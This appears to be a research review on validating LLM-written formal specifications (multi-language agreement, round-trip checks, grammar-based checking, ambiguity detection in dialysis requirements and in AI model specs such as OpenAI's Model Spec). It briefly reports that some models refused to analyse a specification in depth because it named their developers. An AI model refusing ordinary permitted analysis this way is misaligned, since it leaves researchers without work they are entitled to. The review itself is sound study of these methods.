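Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, answered the questions about them and reviewed the results. Acar and Goldweber acknowledge that the same misreading can therefore occur in all three roles. The writer and the judge also received the same background text, so an error in that text could affect both, much as a shared list of facts undermined the agreement in Maji's early trials. A natural test would be to use a different model as the judge, but the study does not do this.

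The graph's narrow questions can also fail to reveal an omission that two formulas share. In one published exchange, the rule says that a server with a certain network setting must be "Nitro-based", which refers to a family of AWS hardware, and must be in a subnet that supports IPv6. In the abbreviated log, the stronger formula requires the template to name some server type, and the weaker one does not. The model correctly refused to move to the weaker formula. But neither formula, as described, requires the server type to be Nitro-based, and the model could not learn this from a question about how the formulas differ.

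This problem is most serious when all ten candidates are equivalent, as they were for 44 of the 64 rules. The graph then has no arrows, so the model has no questions to answer and the implementation accepts the single class without any check. All the selection methods based on the ten candidates also give the same result. The procedure would therefore not detect a mistake that all ten runs made.

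Acar and Goldweber write that they deployed templates "for each property", which suggests that they could have checked these 44 formulas too. But they report the expert's verdicts only for the 20 disputed rules, and the appendices contain no results for the other 44. The audit in the larger study likewise covered only statements on which the candidates disagreed. The finding that the graph was safe in all 20 cases therefore applies only to the disputed rules, not to all 64.

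Some of the 44 formulas may well be wrong. In the experiment with hardware designs, one of the 19 designs on which all four models agreed was faulty. At that rate, about two of the 44 formulas would be wrong. The larger study gives a more direct reason for concern. In ten of its 152 cases, all the candidates were too weak, even though the prompt had asked for distinct ones. The model had no background information in those cases, which probably made errors more likely, but the cases still show that ten candidates can all miss the same requirement while differing in other ways. If the candidates had not differed, the audit would have skipped those cases. If the deployed templates do cover all 64 rules, checking the 44 formulas against them would be an easy way to find out how often unanimous candidates are wrong.

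## One model writing in two different formal languages

To guard against misreadings that one model repeats, Dai and colleagues change the notation rather than adding other models. The model formalizes the same text in two small languages invented for that task. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves that it means the same as one written in the other language. Dai and colleagues call such languages "contrapuntal", after the musical technique of combining independent melodies.

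Software engineers have long tried to make redundant versions of a program differ. Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed mathematically that programs developed by deliberately different methods are likely to behave differently. Writing a specification in two formal languages applies a similar idea. The model has to build each formula from different constructs, so it may not make the same mistake in both.

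### Cutting the same formulas in two ways

The method starts with ten formalizations of the task in ordinary logic, called seeds, any of which may be wrong. A program treats each seed as a tree and cuts it into fragments. Each fragment becomes a building block of a new language and has gaps where other blocks fit. The program cuts every seed in two different ways, which produces two languages.

The list task from HumanEval can illustrate this. Its too-weak formalization is "r = −1 or (drop(r) and largest(r))", where largest(r) means that i ≤ r for every i with drop(i). Here are two ways to cut it, with □ marking a gap:

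- Language A: "r = −1 or □", "drop(r) and □", "largest(r)"
- Language B: "r = −1 or □", "□ and □", "drop(r)", "largest(r)"

The formula is a chain of three blocks in language A and a branching tree of four blocks in language B. Both versions have the same meaning, but renaming the blocks doesn't turn one into the other. If it did, the model could write the same formula twice under different names, and comparing the languages would be an ordinary vote.

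Adding just the block "□ and largest(r)" to language B would remove this difference, because the formula could again be a chain of three blocks, as in A. After processing each seed, the program therefore uses a solver to check whether any seed can take the same shape in both languages. If one can, the program tries other cuts.

Both languages must also be able to express every seed. Ideally they would be able to express the intended specification, but the program doesn't have it, so it uses the seeds instead. Dai and colleagues tested the list task without this requirement by building each language from a different half of the seeds. One language then produced no correct specifications and the other produced seven, so no correct pair could match, and the method accepted a wrong specification that matched across the languages. When the languages were contrapuntal, both contained fragments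 that allow −1 only under a condition, and the method accepted correct specifications.

Once the languages are ready, the model writes ten specifications in each. The method keeps every candidate that has at least one equivalent in the other language. This rule is fairly loose, because ten candidates in each language make 100 pairs. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of containing a particular mistake, that mistake has a 42% chance of appearing in both languages, (1 − 0.9¹⁰)². The method can also accept specifications with different meanings for the same task.

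### Why a common mistake might stop matching

Among Qwen3.6-Flash's 30 formalizations of the list task, the most common mistake outnumbered the correct meaning by eight to five. An earlier paper on choosing between programs helps explain why a second notation might change the outcome. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, use a version of the agreement formula that counts each wrong meaning separately. If p₀ is the probability of the correct meaning and p₁, p₂ and so on are those of the wrong ones, the share of matching pairs that are correct is

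p₀² / (p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + …)

For the list task, this is 5² / (5² + 8² + …), or at most 28%. That is better than the 17% for a single candidate, but a matching pair is still much more likely to be wrong than right. Squaring the probabilities gives the most common mistake extra weight.

Now suppose that the second specification comes from a different language, in which the probabilities are q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on. The share becomes

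p₀q₀ / (p₀q₀ + p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …)

If the correct meaning still appeared in 5 of 30 candidates but the common mistake fell to 2 of 30, the share would rise to 25 / (25 + 16), or 61%, ignoring rarer mistakes. The second language can raise the share without making the model more accurate, as long as it makes different mistakes common and does not make the correct meaning much rarer.

The 2025 paper changed the task instead of the notation. For example, it had a model write one program to compute an output and another to recover the input, then checked whether the two were consistent. The new method keeps the task the same, so there is no need to work out what the "inverse" of a specification would be. But it may not help much if the model misunderstands the text, because the misunderstanding can arise before the model starts to write in either language. It seems better suited to catching slips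 in the writing, such as a forgotten condition.

### Results on 336 tasks

Dai and colleagues tested the method on 161 tasks from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and on 175 harder contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They used GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter with and without thinking mode, and allowed 30 responses per task. The plurality vote used all 30 to write candidates. The two-language method used ten for seeds and ten for each language. A third method, round-trip checking, translated ten formalizations into English and back and kept those whose meaning had not changed.

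A specification counted as correct if it allowed all the right outputs in the tests and rejected at least one wrong output from every mutant. GPT-5.5 wrote the 779 mutants for HumanEval+. The 2,587 for LiveCodeBench included 1,618 real wrong submissions. A specification can meet this demanding standard and still contain an error that the tests miss.

The table shows the share of accepted specifications that were correct, averaged over the tasks for which each method accepted something:

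| Tasks and model | No selection | Round-trip check | Plurality vote | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 17% | 19% | 21% | 38% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 23% | 40% | 35% | 50% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash, thinking | 31% | 54% | 43% | 65% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 7% | 9% | 10% | 38% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 9% | 18% | 21% | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash, thinking | 12% | 29% | 29% | 59% |

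The two-language method did best in all six settings. It beat the plurality vote by an average of 22 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 37.

The paper's headline gains of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench are relative improvements over the best competing method in each setting. In absolute terms, they are about 5 and 14 percentage points. The measure behind them counts every accepted specification equally, so tasks with many accepted specifications weigh more. On this measure, round-trip checking was slightly ahead in one setting, Qwen3.6-Flash with thinking on HumanEval+ (70.6% against 68.8%).

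The remaining errors were mostly the less dangerous kind. In both Qwen settings on LiveCodeBench, every accepted specification that allowed all the correct outputs also rejected every mutant. The specifications counted as wrong either rejected a correct output, which makes them too strong, or left the solver unable to decide.

### The price in coverage

The two-language method accepted specifications for 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks, compared with 64.6% for round-trip checking and 73.3% for the plurality vote. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 8.8%, 52.0% and 48.8%. Part of the two-language method's advantage may therefore come from accepting specifications only for easier tasks.

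Multiplying each method's average coverage by its average correctness gives a rough idea of the outcome for every 100 tasks:

| Method | HumanEval+: correct | HumanEval+: wrong | LiveCodeBench: correct | LiveCodeBench: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 24 | 49 | 10 | 39 |
| Round-trip check | 24 | 40 | 10 | 42 |
| Two languages | 15 | 15 | 4 | 5 |

By this estimate, using two languages instead of the vote on HumanEval+ avoids about 34 wrong specifications but loses about nine correct ones. Keeping 30 of the vote's choices at random would leave about ten correct and 20 wrong, so the two-language method selects better than chance.

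Dai and colleagues point out that the seeds included a correct specification for only 39.2% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0% of LiveCodeBench tasks. The vote's coverage is far higher, so it must often have accepted incorrect specifications. They cite as an advantage that their own method's coverage is closest to these limits, but that alone means little, since about half of what the method accepts is wrong.

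A more informative comparison would allow the vote to abstain, as the new method does. If the vote accepted only its 30 best-supported choices per 100 tasks, and those included all 24 correct ones, 80% would be correct, compared with 51% for the new method. Class size is not a reliable enough guide to reach 80%, but the study does not show how close a stricter vote would come. The strongest competitor in the 2025 paper on programs was a vote of this kind, which accepted a class only if it held at least half of the samples.

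### How much the notation contributed

To test whether a second language makes matching mistakes rarer, Dai and colleagues measured how often two wrong specifications meant the same. Putting these rates into the agreement formula from the first section requires the accuracy of the members. The figures below use the average for specifications without any selection, 23% on HumanEval+ and 9% on LiveCodeBench:

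| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pairs that match, one language | 25.2% | 10.1% |
| Wrong pairs that match, two languages | 21.9% | 5.7% |
| Agreeing pairs that are correct by the formula, one language | 27% | 10% |
| Agreeing pairs that are correct by the formula, two languages | 30% | 16% |

The coincidence rate fell by about an eighth on HumanEval+ and by almost half on LiveCodeBench. According to the formula, this should raise the share of correct agreements by only three to six percentage points. The lead over the plurality vote was about 18 points on HumanEval+ and 26 on LiveCodeBench, so fewer shared errors probably explain only part of that lead.

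The other likely causes are easier tasks and more accurate members. The model receives fragments of ten earlier attempts when it writes in the new languages, which may help it produce a correct specification. If accuracy on HumanEval+ rose from 23% to 32%, the formula would give the observed 51% without any further change in the coincidence rate. Dai and colleagues do not report how accurate the candidates in the new languages were before matching. That figure would help to separate these explanations.

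An ablation, a test with part of the method removed, used the two languages built from separate halves of the seeds. Correctness fell by a relative 15% when every specification counted equally and by a relative 34.5% when every task did. The result shows that using just any two invented languages is not enough. But the ablation dropped two requirements at once, that the languages differ in structure and that both can express every seed, so the loss could come from either change. Comparing the method with a version in which the model writes twice in one of the invented languages would show more directly what the second language adds.

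### Tokens, time-outs and missed matches

The two-language method used 1.4 times as many tokens as the plurality vote and 2.5 times as many as round-trip checking. Most of the increase came from longer prompts, which have to explain the invented blocks. The model's answers were shorter than in the vote. Providers usually charge more for output than for input, so the price difference may be smaller than the token difference.

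Of the 216 failures that Dai and colleagues analysed, 84 were wrong acceptances. In most of these, none of the seeds was correct, and the wrong seeds tended to agree more than in comparable tasks. The method therefore works least well when the model repeatedly produces the same wrong interpretation, which is also when a vote looks most convincing.

In the other 132 cases, the method failed to accept a correct specification:

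| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| No valid candidates in at least one language | 45 |
| No match found, with at least one comparison unresolved | 38 |
| No match, with every pair proved different | 30 |
| No suitable pair of languages found | 19 |

The 45 cases include candidates with syntax errors and candidates that ignored the invented blocks. A stronger solver might resolve some of the 38 unresolved cases, which were mostly time-outs. In the 30 cases where every pair differed, the languages may have led the model to interpret an ambiguous text in different ways, as happened with one HumanEval task about an empty word.

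### From logic to English and back

Round-trip checking produces a second formalization to compare with the first, without requiring a new formal language. The model formalizes a rule, translates the result into English, and then formalizes that English in a separate call. Amrollahi and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. They gave the models a fixed vocabulary for each subject, and the solver resolved every comparison in under a second.

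Across both models and both sets of rules, 258 of 453 formalizations passed the first time. When one failed, a model compared the original text, both formulas and the English version, and named the first step that had changed the meaning. The system then redid that step and those after it, up to three times per rule. This raised the number that passed to 378, or 83%.

The system keeps trying until the formulas match, so the pass rate can rise without the formalizations getting better. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore used a separate language model to compare the original rules with the English versions. It flagged 15% of the passing rules as contradictory or unrelated both before and after the repairs, and 31% of the rules that still failed after the repairs. The repairs thus added 120 passing rules with no apparent loss of quality, although this automatic comparison is unreliable on legal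 text.

There is little evidence from human judgement. One of the researchers read 25 formalizations by Claude without seeing the solver's verdict, and judged 13 of the 14 passing ones faithful, compared with 8 of the 11 failing ones. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The 8 faithful formalizations that failed also suggest that many failures are false alarms, caused by a bad translation of a good formula.

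A second model helped with the repairs. When GPT-5.2 diagnosed its own failures, it attributed nearly all of them to the first step, and 184 of its 226 formalizations eventually passed. That number rose to 208 when Claude made the diagnoses but did nothing else. But GPT-5.2's tendency to pick the first step largely disappeared without the instruction to check the steps in order, so a better prompt might have achieved much of the same gain.

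A more basic weakness of the method is that the solver never compares anything with the original text. Suppose a rule says that drivers must stop for a school bus unless a barrier divides the road, and the first formula omits the exception. An accurate English translation of that formula will omit it too, and so will an accurate formula based on that English. If these last two steps were perfect, every formula would pass, right or wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect an omission that both formulas share.

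*FOL-Proof* demonstrates this weakness by planting single errors in correct formulas and putting both versions through a round trip using small open models. On two benchmarks with simple sentences, the check accepted more than 90% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22% and 16% of the faulty ones. On a third benchmark with longer sentences, it rejected about 99% of the formulas, correct and faulty alike. The check measured how well a formula survived translation, not whether it matched its source.

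A model's own mistakes may be easier to catch than planted ones, because a text that confuses the model once may confuse it again in a different way. That could explain why specifications selected by round-trip checking still did better than unselected ones in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

### A grammar in place of a second model

*FOL-Proof* checks a language model's formula against the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand, rather than against more output from a language model. The grammar gives the possible readings of a sentence, a fixed program turns each reading into logic, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. For "every student saw a teacher", the grammar allows both the reading in which all the students saw the same teacher and the one in which they may have seen different teachers, so a formula for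 either reading passes.

*FOL-Proof* rejects a formula only if a complete search finds that it matches none of the readings. If the tool runs out of time or meets a construction it cannot handle, it abstains. In the three planted-error tests, it correctly classified all 64,630 formulas, which included both correct and deliberately altered ones. On translations produced by language models, it agreed with the reference answers in at least 99.7% of cases on each of four benchmarks.

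These results are much better than those of any vote or round trip in the comparison, but the competing checks used models with only a few billion parameters. The best of these checks reached a balanced accuracy of 64% on the benchmark with longer sentences. Accepting every well-formed formula would have scored 78% there, because many of the translations had invalid syntax. The competing checks would probably do better with stronger models.

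The grammar is also less independent than it appears. Benchmarks write the same facts in different ways, so the researchers used a language model to help write conversion rules for each benchmark, and tested those rules on benchmark examples. The rules are fixed once written, but a mistake in a rule would recur in every sentence the rule applies to. Preparing the system for a new subject would require similar work.

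Accepting any possible reading can also let errors through. On one benchmark, *FOL-Proof* wrongly accepted 42 formulas for sentences of the form "As are not B". The models' formulas meant "not every A is B", which the grammar allows, but people normally mean that no A is B. In a security policy, the same confusion could turn "guests are not administrators" into a rule that permits some guests to be administrators. That specification would be too weak, even though the model's output matched a reading derived separately from the grammar.

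Coverage depends on the text. When *FOL-Proof* had to approve every premise and the question before a reasoning program could answer, all the answers were correct, but the program answered only 26% of the questions on one benchmark, 57% on another and 70% on a third. The supported English excludes most statements about time, as well as words such as "must" and "may" when they express obligation or possibility. The supported logic has no functions, so it cannot express a[i − 1] in the list task. The method would therefore abstain on many ordinary software requirements.

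## Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity in dialysis machine requirements

The voting methods described so far treat disagreement mainly as a reason to distrust the candidates. Disagreement can also help writers find ambiguous sentences in the text before anyone builds on them. Researchers have applied this idea to software requirements and to written rules for how AI systems should behave.

People who formalize requirements by hand routinely find ambiguities in them. In *Integrating Formal Methods into Medical Software Development*, Arcaini, Bonfanti and colleagues (2017) modelled the software of a hemodialysis machine, which filters waste from a patient's blood. They count finding ambiguities in the original document among the main benefits of formal specification.

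In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) automate the search with a tool called VERIMED. They tested it on 64 safety requirements for the same machine, taken from Mashkoor's *The Hemodialysis Machine Case Study*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the formalizations, so this is repeated sampling from one model rather than an ensemble of different models.

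### Three readings of a temperature range

One requirement is that the temperature of the dialysis fluid "must be within 33 to 40°C". For each requirement, VERIMED asks the model for five separate formalizations that use a fixed list of 85 variables. A solver then compares every pair in both directions, looking for a machine state that one formula allows and the other forbids. Hall and Eiers illustrate this with three formulas for a temperature T:

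- 33 < T < 40
- 33 ≤ T ≤ 40
- 33 < T ≤ 40

The first two differ at both 33°C and 40°C, the first and third only at 40°C, and the second and third only at 33°C. The solver therefore reduces the disagreement to two concrete cases, and an engineer doesn't need to read any logic to decide whether each is allowed.

VERIMED then shows the model a formula from each equivalence class, along with the disputed cases, and has it rewrite the requirement until five new formalizations agree. The user sees the rewritten text and can edit it only after that. In this case, the model added the word "inclusive".

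That choice is probably right. Another requirement specifies an alarm when the temperature falls below 33°C, which suggests that 33°C itself is acceptable, and Mashkoor lists 33 to 40°C as the range that users can set. But this evidence comes from the rest of the document, and the five runs showed only that there was a question.

### Twelve flagged requirements

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (19%) because their formalizations differed. After rewriting, all 12 converged on a single meaning.

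Some flags point to real defects. For example, two requirements limit how much air a sensor may detect in the blood. The limit is 0.2 mL at flows of 0 to 200 mL/min and 0.3 mL at flows of 200 to 400 mL/min, so both apply at exactly 200 mL/min. The rewritten text applies the lower, more cautious limit at that flow. VERIMED's separate check for contradictions would not have found the overlap, because it tests only whether at least one machine state satisfies all the requirements.

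Other flags may result from how the readings were counted. Hall and Eiers report 14 different readings of one requirement and six each of two others, although five runs should produce at most five. They also report that only 44% of pairs agreed before rewriting, but with five formulas for each requirement and 52 of the 64 requirements unanimous, at least 81% would have agreed.

Both figures would make sense if the tool sometimes split one run's output into several formulas. The prompt lets a run write its formalization as more than one statement. If one statement activates bypass mode and another disconnects the dialyzer, and the tool compares them as alternative interpretations, it will find a disagreement within a single run. Several rewrites fit this explanation, including one that says both consequences "are required together" and another that only changes "put the machine in bypass"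 to "activate bypass mode".

### Agreement on a doubtful reading

Convergence shows that the model now formalizes the text in one way, which may not be what the engineers meant. Since the model is given a formula from each class before it rewrites the requirement, it could pick one at random and describe it precisely, and the next five runs could still agree. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they do not directly measure whether a formalization matches the intent. They report no human judgement of the 12 flagged requirements or of the other 52.

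Mashkoor's description of the machine allows a partial check, and several rewrites do badly:

| Original requirement | After rewriting | Mashkoor's description |
|---|---|---|
| A pump gives anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume" | Exactly the set rate | Users can set both a continuous rate and a volume for single doses |
| The arterial and venous connectors are connected to the patient "simultaneously" | One is connected if and only if the other is | Staff connect the arterial side, let the tubes fill with blood, then connect the venous side |
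| When returning blood to the patient, the blood pump stops after 400 mL | It stays stopped once the volume is 400 mL or more | Staff can repeat the procedure for another 400 mL |
| After "empty dialyzer" has been confirmed, the blood pump cannot be started | It cannot be started or kept running | Mentions only starting |

The second rewrite is too strong because it forbids the normal way of connecting a patient. The original wording has the same problem if taken literally, so an engineer might have replaced that wording with a rule that applies only during treatment. The third rewrite is also too strong unless the machine counts each round from zero.

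The logic may have caused some of these changes. VERIMED's formulas describe the machine at a single moment and cannot directly express what happened earlier, so a ban on starting the pump tends to become a ban on running it. A rewrite can make the runs agree by removing whatever the logic cannot express.

The 52 unflagged requirements may contain ambiguities too. Suppose a requirement has two readings and the model produces the less common one in a fifth of its runs. The chance that all five runs produce the other reading is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about a third of such requirements would go unflagged. With 20 runs, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the model always produces the same reading, more runs won't reveal the ambiguity.

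### Two experiments without an ensemble

VERIMED's highest scores come from experiments that do not compare repeated formalizations of the same text. In one, Hall and Eiers made 256 faulty versions of the requirements, for example by changing a limit or suppressing an alarm. The solver found that 249 of them (97%) differed in meaning from the original. This shows that the solver can usually detect a change when it has both versions, but not that the original formalization was right.

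In the other experiment, the model answered 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation. The solver checked each answer against the formalized requirements, and the model could revise a rejected answer up to five times:

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Answers finally accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A general notice of rejection | 58.5% |
| The requirements that the answer violated | 80.0% |
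| Those requirements and a concrete counterexample | 98.5% |

Concrete cases helped the model satisfy the solver. But an answer counted as correct if it followed from the formalization, so a specification error could make a wrong answer count as correct.

### Clear and ambiguous programming tasks

Testing whether disagreement reveals ambiguity requires texts already known to be ambiguous. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of such texts, called Orchid, from programming tasks. A model rewrote each clear task in four ambiguous ways. In one rewrite, for example, the task is to find strings that contain a given "pattern", which could mean an exact piece of text or a search expression. People checked all 1,312 rewrites of the 328 tasks in the table below.

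Each model wrote five programs for each text. The conflict rate is the average share of program pairs whose test results differed:

| Model | HumanEval+, clear | HumanEval+, ambiguous | BigCodeBench, clear | BigCodeBench, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14% | 28% | 23% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 17% | 17% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 6% | 22% | 17% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 | 17% | 21% | 13% | 24% |
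| CodeLlama | 24% | 39% | 50% | 48% |
| All five models pooled | 31% | 36% | 51% | 57% |

Ambiguity usually increased disagreement, but programs for clear texts also disagreed, because models make ordinary programming mistakes. If one text in five were ambiguous, only a third of the conflicting pairs would come from ambiguous texts at GPT-4's rates on HumanEval+. With all five models pooled on BigCodeBench, the share would be 22%, barely above the 20% expected from choosing texts at random. Mixing models therefore made disagreement a worse sign of ambiguity, probably because differences in ability added conflicts unrelated to the text.

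These results may understate how well VERIMED's approach works, because the five models date from 2023 and 2024 and a whole program leaves more room for mistakes than a short formula. Asking the models directly whether a text was ambiguous was not a good alternative. Only about half of the texts they flagged were ambiguous, which is what random flagging would achieve on a test with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous texts.

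### Using examples to choose a reading

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, a tool that also rewrites a text when a model's outputs disagree. SpecFix works on programming tasks, many of which include example inputs with their correct outputs. These examples provide evidence of intent that is not available to VERIMED.

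The tool works as follows:

1. A model writes 20 programs from the description, and the tool groups those that give the same outputs on a set of test inputs.
2. The tool selects the largest group that satisfies all the examples. If no group does, the model repairs a program from the largest group until it satisfies them.
3. The model compares the selected program with the rejected ones and makes a small change to the description, so that it fits only the selected behaviour.
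4. The tool samples new programs and keeps the change if they agree more with each other and with the examples.

In one task, a program has to swap the case of all letters in a message and replace each vowel with the letter two places later. Eighteen of DeepSeek-V3's 20 programs swapped the case of the consonants only. A plurality vote would have chosen this reading, but only the other two programs matched the examples, in which "test" becomes "TGST". After SpecFix inserted "Additionally" between the two instructions, all the new programs were correct.

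Examples can also expose an error that every run makes. Another task is to remove all connections in a network "that repeat between the same nodes". This could mean removing every copy or all but the first. All 20 programs kept the first, although the example showed that every copy should be removed. A check based only on disagreement would have missed this ambiguity.

Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with four models on three sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. On average, it changed 43.6% of the descriptions and took about 37 seconds and 6,800 tokens per description. The share of correct programs rose by about 11 percentage points on the changed descriptions, a relative increase of 30.9%, and by about four points across all tasks.

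The changes helped other models less. When one model used descriptions that another had rewritten, the average relative gain was 10.5%, and the share of correct programs fell in 6 of 36 combinations. Some of the rewriting therefore seems to suit a particular model rather than remove an ambiguity that affects every reader. The other models also had less room to improve, since they usually did better on the original descriptions.

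The examples contributed more than the measure of disagreement. Averaged over the individual results, removing the examples from the method lowered the share of correct programs by 2.2 points, while removing the measure of disagreement lowered it by 0.9. (The paper's text attaches these two figures to the wrong versions.)

About 3% of the changes made the results worse. Most of these errors occurred when two groups were nearly equal in size and the tool chose the wrong one. Jia and colleagues therefore tried a version that asks the user to choose between two programs in close cases. It asked about only 10.8% of the changes, and the share of harmful changes fell by half, to 1.6%. Hidden tests made the choices in place of users, so the result assumes that real users would choose well.

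*ClarifySTL* (2026), a tool for requirements about how signals change over time, also samples several formalizations but asks the user to settle any ambiguity before it continues. VERIMED could do the same with the cases its solver finds, for example by asking the dialysis engineers whether the arterial connector may be attached without the venous one.

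## Comparing models to find gaps in the rules for AI behaviour

AI developers also write specifications in ordinary language for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Both companies use these texts to shape their models, so an unclear or contradictory passage can affect many conversations. A solver showed exactly where two readings of the dialysis machine's temperature range differed, but it cannot do the same here because words such as "objective" or "harmful" have no agreed translation into logic. Researchers have instead compared how models behave, or had a model search the text for contradictions.

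OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each rule in the Model Spec has an authority level, and that when rules from different levels conflict, the higher-level rule applies. Some rules are fixed limits, while others are defaults that developers or users can change. For grey areas, the Model Spec lists considerations to weigh. OpenAI aims for rules that are fully consistent with one another, but accepts that some cases at the margins will need judgement.

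### Twelve models and 300,000 dilemmas

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weak points in model specifications by finding requests that models handle differently. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a request in which the two values conflict, plus two versions in which the user clearly favours one side. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The analysis covered about 300,000 requests.

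Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each value in a pair, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the researchers automatically placed every answer on the scales. They calculated the standard deviation of the models' positions for each value and used the larger of the two as the disagreement score. For example, if three of five models score 6 and two score 1, the disagreement is about 2.4. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high. Over 70,000 requests divided most of the models.

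This is a cross-model ensemble, but it doesn't vote on the right answer. Its disagreements serve only to pick out requests worth examining.

### What the disagreements predicted

To connect disagreement with the rules, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of the five OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini) against the Model Spec of April 2025. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each read the whole document and decided whether an answer complied. An answer failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row below covers 1,000 requests:

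| Requests | All five models comply | Some comply | None complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

The researchers treat the last column as the best sign of a defect in the text. If five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them. Such cases were 4.6 times as common among requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed as in the random sample. They made up 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least.

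But ordinary violations were also much more common where models disagreed. At least one model failed on 82.1% of the requests that divided OpenAI's models, compared with 23.9% of the random sample. Among the requests where at least one model failed, all five failed on 6.2% in the divided group and 4.6% in the random sample. Disagreement therefore mainly predicted that some model would break the rules, and given that one had, it only slightly raised the chance that all five had. The similarity of the two shares may still support the researchers' case, because when answers vary more, at least one should be more likely to comply with a clear text.

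The number of apparent defects also depends heavily on the judges. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, whereas random verdicts at the same overall rates would agree on about 52%. Among the requests with the most disagreement, every model failed to comply in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer.

Some of the judges' disagreements point to ambiguity in the rules. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied an otherwise accurate outline. o3 judged the outline acceptable because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it broke the accuracy rules because it deliberately left out established theories. The rules did not make clear whether an omission can count as an inaccuracy.

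Zhang and colleagues discuss examples like this in detail, and their figures show that disagreement between models is a useful way to choose which requests to read. But they do not count how many of the flagged requests exposed a defect that a human reader would confirm, so it is unclear how much of that reading would be worthwhile.

### The documents since 2025

The models and the text in this experiment are now out of date. In 2025 the Model Spec was the only detailed public document of its kind. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was moving from a simple list of principles towards explaining why the model should act in certain ways. *Claude's constitution* contrasts giving a model clear rules with cultivating judgement that it can apply in context.

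OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganized the document around five values for models: serving what people actually intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to decide for themselves, and taking care in their work. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style so that models can adapt to each user. Models should still approach questions objectively by default. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that request from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

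In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and notes that the five values often conflict. Dilemmas like those Zhang and colleagues generated are therefore still relevant, although the error rates they reported may not apply to the new text. Where a developer now relies on judgement instead of a detailed rule, two models can also answer differently without either violating the document.

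### Searching the text for contradictions

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpec, a method that searches the specification itself for pairs of rules that no response could satisfy together. A specification with such a pair is too strong because, in some situation, it rejects every possible response.

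The researchers tested only OpenAI's Model Spec, in the version of 18 August 2026. They first replaced the names of companies and models, because some models refused to analyse the document in depth when it mentioned their developers. VeriSpec then worked as follows:

1. A coding agent divided the document into 405 rules. For each rule it recorded the authority level, when the rule applies, what it requires, and any examples or exceptions that affect its meaning.
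2. The method grouped rules on related topics and at the same authority level into 32 sets of 5 to 26 rules. It ignored conflicts between levels because the document already says which rule wins.
3. Claude Opus 5 examined each set five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no response could satisfy both rules, and show that the surrounding text did not resolve the problem.
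4. Two people independently reviewed each reported conflict, and discussed any case on which they differed.

The model reported 13 distinct conflicts, and the reviewers confirmed five:

| Situation | One rule | The other rule |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires the model to omit something and forbids it to say so | Obey applicable law | Tell the user about legally required omissions |
| A user wants comments added to broken code, and only code in reply | Leave everything else unchanged | Code should typically run |
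| A developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" | Transform the text without comment | Point out false premises |
| A user wants a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal | State clearly that human rights violations are wrong | Do not impose an objective viewpoint on fiction |
| A parent who has put a child at risk says, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom" | The model may follow norms of politeness | Do not flatter the user |

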